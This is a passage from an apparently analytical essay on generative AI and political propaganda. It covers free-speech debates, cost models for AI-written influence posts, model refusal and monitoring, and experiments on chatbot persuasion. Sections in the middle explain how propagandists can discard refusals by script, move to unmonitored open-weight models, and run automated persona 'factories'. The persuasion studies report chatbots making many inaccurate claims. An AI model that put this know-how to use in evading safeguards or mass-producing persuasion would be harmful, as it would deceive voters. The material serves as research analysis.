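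The Patriot Post's *The Steep Cost of Cheap Speech* (2017) quotes Volokh as saying that speech law depends on often unspoken assumptions about how the market for speech works, and that it may have to change if new technology makes them false. Wu's essay reads almost like a follow-up to that remark. But Volokh also stressed the danger of letting the government intervene whenever it thinks it has found a "market failure".

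Volokh looked back on these predictions in *What Cheap Speech Has Done* (2021). The version serialised on his group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, opens with the journalist A. J. Liebling's 1960 remark that freedom of the press belongs only to those who own one. Volokh finds that far more people now own something like a press. They can address large groups, make recordings and videos, and win a following without approval from the mainstream media. Money, fame and credentials still count, so he claims only "greater" equality. He also accepts that cheap speech helps people spread good and evil views and true and false claims, and says that this has revived calls for intermediaries to restrict what people post. In *How Cheap Speech Underserves and Overheats Democracy*, Magarian (2021) agrees that much of Volokh's democratic vision came true, but thinks democracy has gained less from it than Volokh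 hoped.

The internet made publishing cheap, but somebody still had to write, design and translate the material, and AI now does much of that work. The Russian immigrants whose convictions Holmes objected to had circulated one leaflet in English and one in Yiddish. The same small group could now draft a leaflet in thirty languages within a day. Simon and Altay note that Indian campaigns used AI for translation in 2024, and think such tools could help linguistic minorities and rural voters whom the mainstream media often neglect. Fact-checkers and election officials may gain too. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested AI-written material meant to prepare people for false rumours before they hear them.

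How much cheap content helps smaller groups compete depends on which cost was keeping them out. Suppose a campaign needs $20,000 of writing, film and translation before anyone sees it. A national party with $1.5 million can run one, but a local charity with $15,000 can't. If AI makes the content almost free, the charity can enter and spend its $15,000 on reaching people, but the party can still outspend it by a hundred to one on adverts. If attention is the main constraint, as the sceptics say, cheap content helps small groups publish but does much less to help them reach an audience.

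AI can also do the work of skilled people whom small groups could never hire. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children. A large charity like that can afford canvassers, but a village hospice probably can't, so the hospice might gain more from AI. But if every charity uses AI, they will compete for much the same donors.

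Nyhan and colleagues support part of this argument. They expect AI to matter most where it eases limits on actors with little capacity of their own. Those actors include dissidents and hospices, but also the person in Gaibandha with a script for fake headlines. Governments can use the same models to drown out dissidents.

### The danger of giving officials the power to police it

Civil libertarians have a second argument, which doesn't depend on cheap speech equalising anything. If the government suppresses AI falsehoods, an official has to decide which statements are false. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American advocacy group, gives an example. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent a letter threatening to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump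 last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answer objectively wrong and treated it as a possible deception of consumers. He had earlier represented Missouri in a lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19. Bailey's letter didn't lead to a lawsuit, but FIRE thinks the threat alone puts pressure on a company to change its answers.

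Federal officials have proposed something similar on a larger scale. In *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission*, written for The Future of Free Speech, Kazaryan (2026) objects to a draft policy under which the commission would ask whether a chatbot's answers reflect "ideological objectives". Kazaryan argues that the commission would then be judging the truth and political slant of individual answers to contested questions.

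AI makes this power more dangerous than it was in 1918, when the government had to find the people handing out leaflets. If officials could dictate what a few popular chatbots say, one order would change the answers millions of people receive, and most of them would never know. Barthold compares this to the library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where revised histories replace politically awkward books, except that a chatbot can be rewritten much faster. Nyhan and colleagues, who are not campaigning on the issue, also warn that state control over AI development could build a regime's preferred account of events into the technology.

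These groups exist to defend free expression or to resist regulation of technology, so they have more reason to look for cases like Bailey's than for harm by fake accounts. FIRE had also filed a brief in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, and it promotes a bill that would make federal officials disclose their contacts with such companies about content. Both FIRE and Barthold argue that the First Amendment protects what AI systems write, which would also help AI companies in court. Bailey's letter is still good evidence of what an official may try to do.

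However, this evidence concerns official control of chatbots' answers, whereas many of the proposals from Wu and from Schroeder and colleagues concern fake accounts and hidden coordination. A law against fake accounts would give an attorney general less scope to punish an unwelcome opinion than a law against false answers would, but it wouldn't remove the risk. Bailey relied on consumer protection, which FIRE says is meant for things like faulty toasters.

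### Where the sceptics and the civil libertarians part

Both groups think that alarm about AI exceeds the evidence for it, that most people are harder to fool than it implies, and that sweeping rules would do harm. Simon and Altay, like FIRE, warn that governments might restrict legitimate speech while trying to stop AI manipulation, and add that governments themselves use AI for propaganda.

They disagree about how much AI matters. Simon and Altay call its benefits for democracy still very speculative and expect both the good and the bad effects to be small, whereas the equalising argument works only if the good effects are large enough to notice. The two groups also disagree about regulation. Simon and Altay don't want AI companies to be free to do as they like, and they favour monitoring and regulating harmful uses in elections. Barthold thinks most of the proposals he reviews, such as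 bans on AI companions for minors, are unconstitutional, and he sees only limited scope for others.

If researchers showed that a swarm of AI agents had swung a national election, the sceptics' main claim would be wrong. Civil libertarians could accept the finding and still argue, as Schauer would, that officials with the power to prevent such interference would do more damage over time. Their argument would be weakened more if several democracies policed fake accounts for years without using that power against government critics.

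## How much cheaper the content has become

Sceptics and civil libertarians both accept that AI has made propaganda cheaper to write. The fullest public estimate of the saving is Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It models only the cost of writing short social media posts. The prices in the model are three years old, but they matter much less than how much checking people still do.

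### What a post costs with and without a machine

Each post costs *w*/*L*, where *w* is the writer's hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts they write in an hour. Musser took both figures from journalists' reports on Russian operations. In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency advertised jobs at the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour, and staff who ran its Twitter accounts wrote five or six tweets an hour. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, an operation with apparent links to the agency, offered a reporter a job paying $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. Musser let wages and output vary independently across these ranges, which puts the cost of a post between $0.06 and $1.91, with a mean of $0.44.

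The 44-cent mean combines two different kinds of work. Cyber Front Z's pay and quota work out at 6 to 14 cents a comment, and the older agency's at 46 cents to $1.91 a tweet. The mean is therefore too high for hasty comments and probably too low for posts by an invented character who has to stay believable. A campaign that needs only hasty comments can save less on each one.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Musser assumed 40 tokens a post. At 2023 prices, a post cost $0.0024 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and $0.0006 with a cheaper rival. A propagandist who ran a model on their own machines might pay up to ten times as much, so Musser put the cost of generating a post (*IC*, for "inference cost") between $0.0006 and $0.024.

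### Why human checking limits the saving

Musser thought most campaigns would still want a person to check what the machine wrote. That adds two more quantities. The first, α, is how many times faster a person can prompt for a draft and review it than write a post from scratch. The other, *p*, is the share of drafts that are good enough to use, perhaps after a light edit. Each draft costs *w*/(α*L*) in the reviewer's wages plus *IC* for the machine. Since only a share *p* of drafts are usable, the cost of each usable post is that sum divided by *p*. Using the machine is cheaper when

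(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*.

Suppose a handwritten post costs $0.44, a person reviews five times as fast as they write, the machine costs 1 cent a draft, and three drafts in four are usable. Each draft then costs 8.8 cents to review and 1 cent to generate, or 9.8 cents in total. Dividing by 0.75 gives about 13 cents per usable post, a saving of 70 per cent. Over ten million posts, the bill falls from $4.4 million to $1.3 million. For a campaign of that size, Musser estimates an average saving of about $3 million, with a 95 per cent range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

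The machine can save money even when most of its drafts are unusable. Because *IC* is so small, it does so roughly when α times *p* exceeds 1. Someone who reviews five times as fast as they write can discard nearly four drafts in five and still save money. Musser tried values of α from 2 to 10 and found that, on average, the machine began to save money once 25 per cent of its drafts were usable (95 per cent range: 12 to 51 per cent). Models had probably passed that threshold already. In an earlier experiment that Musser cites, GPT-3 wrote 18 propaganda articles and only two missed the intended point.

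The least well-supported number in the model is α. Nobody has published a measurement of how fast propagandists review drafts, so Musser had to take the value from studies of programmers using AI to suggest code, one of which implied about 4.3.

If nobody reviews the posts, the only cost left is *IC*. At 1 cent a post, the saving is about 98 per cent, and it stays above 95 per cent as long as *IC* is below 2.2 cents. Musser thought this could suit a campaign meant only to distract people, like the Chinese government's cheerful comments, because the quality of each post hardly matters. It is risky for other campaigns. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's stock refusal message, which any reviewer would have caught.

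### What has changed since 2023

In September 2026 OpenAI charged 50 cents per million tokens of output for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model. At that price a 40-token post cost $0.00002, a 120th of what Musser assumed for GPT-4. Sending 500 tokens of instructions with each post would add $0.00005, so ten million posts would cost about $700. The price of the best models has fallen much less. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives $40 per million tokens of output for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $60 for GPT-4 in Musser's paper.

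Most of the fall is in the price of a given level of ability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates five- to tenfold a year. Epoch's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, but none tests whether a model can write a passable tweet. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years after models first reach a given level. That slower rate is probably the better guide here, since models learned to write passable tweets years ago. The price drop from GPT-4 to Luna works out at a little over fourfold a year.

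Competition is part of the reason. When OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by about 80 per cent in July, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that American companies were under pressure from cheaper Chinese models to justify their prices.

These price cuts barely change the saving if a person still reviews every draft. Even if *IC* were zero, the 13-cent post would cost just under 12 cents, and the saving would rise from 70 to 73 per cent. Better drafts and faster reviewing increase the saving more. The values of α and *p* in the fourth and fifth rows below are guesses, and the 2026 rows assume *IC* is a hundredth of a cent.

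| How the campaign works | α | *p* | Cost per post | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes every post | – | – | 44 cents | – |
| A person reviews every draft, 2023 prices | 5 | 0.75 | 13.1 cents | 70% |
| The same, 2026 prices | 5 | 0.75 | 11.7 cents | 73% |
| The same, with better drafts | 5 | 0.95 | 9.3 cents | 79% |
| Better drafts and faster reviewing | 10 | 0.95 | 4.6 cents | 89% |
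| Nobody reviews, 2023 prices | – | – | 1 cent | 98% |
| Nobody reviews, 2026 prices | – | – | 0.01 cents | over 99.9% |

The biggest effect of better models may be that campaigns stop checking every draft. If a reviewer checks one draft in twenty and the rest go out unchecked, the wages come to less than half a cent a post, a saving of about 99 per cent. The campaign then publishes any bad drafts the reviewer didn't see. That would have been reckless when one draft in four was bad, but many propagandists would probably accept it at one in a hundred.

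### Refusals, monitoring and open-weight models

A model's usefulness to a propagandist also depends on whether it will comply with the request. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns, and measured how often the post kept the harmful claim intact or made it worse. The share ranged from 9 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91 per cent for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always produced a post, but in 35 per cent of cases it took most of the harm out of the claim, so the post would be of little use to the campaign. All the requests were in English, and the researchers think models would comply more often in other languages.

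These shares roughly approximate *p*, though they measure how often the models complied, not whether the posts were any good. If α is 5, a model's output has to be usable a little over a fifth of the time for the model to save money, so the three Claude models (9 to 13 per cent) would not and the other fourteen would. But Musser's formula assumes that a person spends time on every failed draft, and a simple script can discard refusals before anyone sees them. At a tenth of a cent per request, eleven requests to get one post would cost about a cent. Refusals may deter propagandists more by drawing attention to the account than by raising costs.

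The savings also depend on whose propaganda it is. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, complied with 96 per cent of requests about harmless political facts but only 18 per cent of those about facts critical of China. Musser stressed that *p* describes a model on a particular task, so a dissident and a state broadcaster could get different savings from the same software.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Musser assumed that each closure takes up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, which costs the propagandist $6.84 on average. If the propagandist's only alternative were writing by hand, the company would have to catch about 4 per cent of drafts to make the propagandist give up on AI.

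Propagandists can also switch, though, to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's supervision. Suppose the best one is 90 per cent as reliable as the monitored model. In the worked example, switching to it raises the cost of a post from 13.1 to 14.5 cents, or by about $145,000 over ten million posts. Monitoring can't cost the propagandist more than that, because beyond that point they would switch. Musser puts the limit at under $250,000 whenever both models are usable more than half the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives $740,000 for models at 75 and 70 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly $94,000 its own formula gives.) A summary that CSET published with the paper estimates that detecting about 1 per cent of drafts may be enough to make propagandists switch.

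Open-weight models have since become better and cheaper. The best ones that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Larger ones are also available, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone may download and use commercially, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026). Most of the open-weight models that Quelle and colleagues tested complied 62 to 91 per cent of the time.

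Musser's argument about monitoring is therefore stronger now than in 2023, at least on cost. Monitoring still catches people who choose convenience over secrecy, and Anthropic found the campaigns in Bangladesh and France this way.

A government would gain little by training its own model from scratch. Musser estimated that spending $600 to adapt an open-weight model would pay for itself after about 130,000 posts, if the alternative was a model whose monitoring caught one draft in a thousand. Spending $4.6 million to train a model from scratch would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts, because a person would still be reviewing the drafts. Without a reviewer, it could pay for itself after 10.7 million posts.

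### Articles, conversations, voices and pictures

Longer texts are also cheap. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write false news articles and recorded the cost of each article. The average cost ranged from 0.13 cents with the cheapest model to 4.3 cents with the most expensive, and was 1.45 cents overall. At that overall average, the 8,913 articles that the French agency published would have cost about $130. These figures exclude failed attempts and the cost of checking an article, which was about 18 cents when an AI agent did it.

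Translation adds very little to the cost. A 1,000-word article is roughly 1,500 tokens, so at Luna's prices translating it into one language costs about a tenth of a cent, and translating it into twenty costs about 2 cents. Languages whose scripts take more tokens per word would cost somewhat more.

For conversations, how much cheaper AI is depends heavily on wages. *Tailored Truths* (2025) priced 15-minute written debates between an AI system and a person. AI was 119 times cheaper than human labour at $2.13 an hour, the pay of trafficked workers in Myanmar's scam compounds according to a news report, and 28 to 45 times cheaper at 50 to 80 cents an hour. Both comparisons imply that the AI system cost less than half a cent per debate. These figures don't include a human reviewer, and adding one would be hard because a person who approves every reply in a live conversation might as well write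 the replies.

Live speech is an exception. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute, or $3 an hour, for a model that holds a spoken conversation, not counting the cost of any other model it uses. That is within the range of wages Musser found for Russian propagandists, so a phone campaign in a poor country might save nothing by replacing its callers with AI. Live translation costs 3.4 cents a minute, or about $2 an hour, which is far less than a professional interpreter costs.

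For pictures, the better-documented change is in quality. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a December 2026 finding that American adults could identify images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, about 71 per cent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54 per cent, close to guessing. In Musser's terms, *p* has risen, and α probably has too, because review time includes any touching up by a designer.

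### The rest of the budget

These savings apply only to the content. In the invented campaign described at the start, content was a fifth of the budget, so making it 70 per cent cheaper cuts the total by 14 per cent, and making it free would cut the total by 20 per cent. If content is half the budget, the total falls by 35 and 50 per cent respectively.

There is little evidence on what share of a propaganda budget goes to content. Musser cites a report that the Internet Research Agency had a budget of $10 million in 2014 and set aside half of it for cash payments, which were probably wages. That half is an upper limit on the share spent on content, as is the five-sixths in RBC's later estimate for the American desk. Musser says in a footnote that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than writing for it.

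In the largest operations, writing posts could take up so little of the budget that having AI write them all for nothing would save very little. Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents suggesting that Russia spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on digital influence. If it spent $200 million, ten million posts at 44 cents each would take up about 2 per cent of that. Russia also pays for articles, videos and websites, so content as a whole takes up a larger share.

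YouTube charges nothing for uploads, so content was probably almost the whole cost for the person in Gaibandha with the fake-news script. Cheaper content therefore cuts costs by the largest proportion for people who spend money on nothing else. They are also the least able to pay for an audience.

### When agents run the accounts as well

In the invented campaign, automation could save at most a fifth of the budget if software only wrote the content. If AI agents also opened accounts, chose which threads to join and answered replies, that limit would rise to 30 per cent, because accounts and websites took another tenth of the budget. The rest went on adverts. The increase is much larger for a campaign run like the one in St Petersburg, which built its audience mainly with staff. If agents could do everything the staff did, the saving could approach the whole wage bill, which was half the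 budget in the 2014 report and five-sixths in RBC's.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda Factories*, describes how such a system could work. One model writes, and a second scores each draft in place of a human reviewer. A control program approves the best drafts, schedules them and keeps a record of earlier conversations so that each persona stays consistent. Another component measures which posts do well and adjusts the rest. A person sets the goals and rules at the start. Olejnik used open-weight models for the writing and scoring and ran them on a powerful laptop, so no AI company could have seen the activity.

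These tests show that the writing and scoring are feasible, but they don't show how good the results are. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), the paper behind the article, used a model rather than human readers to judge the output. It also found that the personas were so consistent that investigators might detect them more easily.

The models themselves would cost very little. Suppose that for each reply, an agent rereads 18,000 tokens, reads 2,000 new ones and writes 200. At DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices, each reply would cost about a twentieth of a cent, mainly because the company charges only $0.003 per million tokens for text the model has already processed. A thousand accounts that each replied 50 times a day would cost about $24 a day. One worker paid the midpoint of Musser's wage range would earn $44 for an eight-hour shift. Prices are twice as high at peak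 times (DeepSeek, 2026), and an agent that had to navigate websites would use many more tokens, but the bill would still be small compared with the wages of hundreds of staff.

Other costs would remain. Platforms close fake accounts, and a campaign has to replace them and make the new ones look established. The campaign also needs internet connections that don't all trace back to one place. Olejnik points out that an operator can swap one model for another in an afternoon, but servers and network connections are harder to change and give investigators more to follow. Agents could raise these costs if a thousand accounts running around the clock are easier to spot than eighty people working shifts.

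### What would settle the size of the saving

The most useful evidence would be one organisation's financial records from before and after it adopted AI, with wages split between writing, running accounts and finding an audience. Court cases and leaks have revealed total budgets and some salaries but not this split, so the share spent on content is a guess. Commercial firms that sell influence campaigns are the most likely source, because they have to quote prices and send invoices.

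Researchers could measure α and *p* without leaks. They could pay people to produce posts for a harmless campaign, some by hand and some by reviewing drafts from a current model, and time them. They could then test how many drafts people can skip reviewing before the published posts get visibly worse. *Small models, big threats* (2026) has already split past operations, including a disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum, into separate tasks to estimate the computing power AI would need for each. Doing the same with hours of human work would show how much of a campaign agents could take over. Platforms hold the other missing figure, how long a fake account run by an agent survives compared with one run by a person.

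Even if the figures on cost are good, propagandists' budgets might not shrink. A propagandist who saves $3 million on writing can keep the money, spend it on adverts, or order three times as many posts.

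## How persuasive AI systems are compared with people

Cheap AI writing lowers the cost of persuading each person only if it is about as persuasive as the writing it replaces. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns with articles by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The two sets were about equally persuasive after a person removed the worst GPT-3 articles. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues reported three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages changed opinions even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

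Those experiments tested text that was the same for every reader. Later experiments let people talk with the AI, and most found larger effects.

### From articles to conversations

In a typical experiment, people rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to change their mind, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive chat. The persuasion effect is in points on this scale, not in percentages of people. An average rise of 10 points could mean that everyone moved from 45 to 55 and changed sides, or that everyone moved from 10 to 20 and nobody changed sides.

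The largest experiments of this kind appeared in *Science* in 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. A much smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

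Chatbots shift opinions about well-known politicians less than opinions about less familiar issues. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe experiments by Lin and colleagues, who had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was over 10 points, presumably because most voters had heard far less about the measure than about Trump and the chatbot could tell them more that was new. Even the smaller effect looks large beside that of political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai estimate changes fewer than one vote in a hundred, though votes changed and points on a scale aren't directly comparable.

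Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI models directly with advertising. Across two experiments with 19,145 participants, they asked people before and after a chat whether they supported a policy, and measured the change in the percentage who did. One policy would let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for it by 13.5 percentage points, and a chat with an AI model raised it by 20.3. On the other issue, a $15 minimum wage, chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points. The comparable figure for a video was 5.9, but it is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study, because the video failed to play in this one.

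People spent longer with the chatbots than with the videos. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, and people also spent time typing replies. A campaign would therefore want to know how many video views it could buy for the price of one conversation.

### Laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

A skilled person in conversation is a harder test for AI than a video, because a person can answer objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an updated version of the study with debaters and canvassers that Simon accepts. They report 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Each participant chatted with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or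 a machine. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the fourth covered donations to charity.

The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy questions and got about eight hours of paid research time. Prizes ran up to £1,000, and the debaters also earned about £8.50 per conversation in bonuses. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

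| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Opinion moved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

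The AI moved opinion by about 13 points overall. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. Even the best of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 behind after it. (The table's 4.6 comes from pooling the experiments.) Their own improvement was about 1 point, which could have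 been chance.

### Why the AI did better

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. Over a whole conversation, that comes to roughly 1,900 words from the AI and fewer than 300 from a coached debater.

To test the effect of reply length and speed, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 50 words and 92 seconds per reply. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95 per cent range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. So the AI could beat the champions by debating about as well as they did, but several times faster.

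The rules of the experiment also slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. People who text voters for real campaigns can paste in prepared answers, so the AI's lead over them might be smaller.

The researchers think speed and length helped because they let the AI make more factual claims, meaning statements that could be checked. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinion moved, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

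The 2025 experiments gave similar results. The researchers randomly assigned the models eight sets of instructions, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and supplying facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appeals to moral values did worse than the bare instruction.

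The results for coached debaters don't fit this explanation well. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that they ended up making four or five. They were then just as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made about twelve, so their claims seem to have been more persuasive on average.

Chen, Kalla and Le's results are harder to reconcile with it. They gave their models the same instruction to supply information and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so. GPT-5 shifted 20.4 per cent of people with a plain instruction to persuade, but only 11.0 per cent with the information instruction. Newer models may offer plenty of facts without being asked, which would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made GPT-5 less persuasive. Chen and colleagues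 also rated 4,790 conversations for the use of ten techniques. They found no link between citing sources and numbers and how far people moved. The strongest link was with suggesting something the person could do, such as calling a state representative. People moved less when the model rebutted their views, though a model may rebut more when somebody is already resisting.

A third explanation is that AI sounds more certain than people do. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude's use of words such as "completely" and "totally" partly explained why it was more persuasive than people. But in the debater experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive. Volume remains the best-supported explanation of the AI's advantage over debaters, but telling a model to use more facts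 does not reliably make it more persuasive.

### More claims, and more false ones

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model to check 466,769 claims, after testing its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate. The models were less accurate when they were most persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o normally made fewer than 10 claims per conversation, of which 78 per cent were accurate. When told to supply information, it made more than 25, of which 62 per cent were accurate. The listener therefore heard about twice as many accurate claims (at least 15, up from fewer than 8) but at least four times as many inaccurate ones (over 9, up from about 2).

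The researchers also estimated that a propagandist who combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of the system's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent across all the conditions they tested.

Lying does not appear to be what made the models persuasive. In one part of the study, the researchers told a model to make things up, and it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models' falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. A propagandist therefore gains little by ordering a model to lie, but also loses no persuasiveness by failing to check what it says.

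That is partly because listeners rarely notice false claims. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with how strongly the listener felt their partner had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

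People do better when they have some way to check. Liu and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader, either another paid person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pushed them towards the right answer or the wrong one. People got 70 per cent right when they took the quiz alone, 62 per cent when humans argued for wrong answers and 55 per cent when Claude did. But Claude's advantage, about 13 points on the first question, shrank by roughly a point with each further question. People who remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became much less willing to follow it on later questions, which did not happen with human persuaders.

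People taking a quiz often know the answer to at least one question, and if they notice a persuader giving a false answer to it, they doubt the persuader's other answers. A voter who hears 37 claims about immigration may not know enough to spot any that are false.

The errors may also favour one side. Vargiu and Nai report that in Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones. This happened across countries and models, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts.

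### Instructions, training and personal data

Models don't seem to shift political opinion much unless they are told to. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had voters discuss a policy with models that weren't told to take a side, and found no detectable effect on their views. When the same models were told to argue one side, opinion moved by more than 10 points compared with the neutral chats, so it matters who writes a chatbot's instructions.

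Extra training after a model is first built can make it more persuasive, and can matter more than the model's size. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one with the largest predicted effect. According to an earlier version of the paper, this raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o had been in August 2024. The method needs many past conversations for training, and the researchers used 56,283.

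Personal data adds much less to an AI's persuasiveness than people often fear. In the same experiments, giving the AI information about the listener increased the effect by 0.43 points, from a base of 8.5. Depending on the method, this information included the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, or details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than a point. Argyle and colleagues found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

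Earlier studies disagreed about whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. *Tailored Truths* cites one that found matching messages to a few demographic traits 70 per cent more effective than sending everyone the single best message, and another in which tailoring made GPT-4's messages no more persuasive. One possible reason for the small effect in conversations is that a chatbot already adjusts to what the person tells it. For example, someone who says she can't afford her rent gives it more useful information than her age and postcode would.

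### How long the change lasts

Much of the persuasive effect fades within weeks. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the experiments on candidates.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the debater experiments in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

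The remaining 1.9 points is small, but it is more than steady decay would leave. An effect that shrank by 60 per cent every month would be down to 1 per cent of its original size after five months, whereas about 14 per cent of this one remained. The comparison is rough, because the monthly and later figures come from different experiments with different models, but it suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts. A campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election would therefore get most of the effect, while one that aims to shift a country's views over several years would get little from a single conversation.

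Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. The quiz results suggest that people can grow warier of a persuader they meet again. In Kalla's study, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by about 1 point, which suggests that repetition alone doesn't produce a large effect, at least when the AI waits for the subject to come up.

### From opinions to actions

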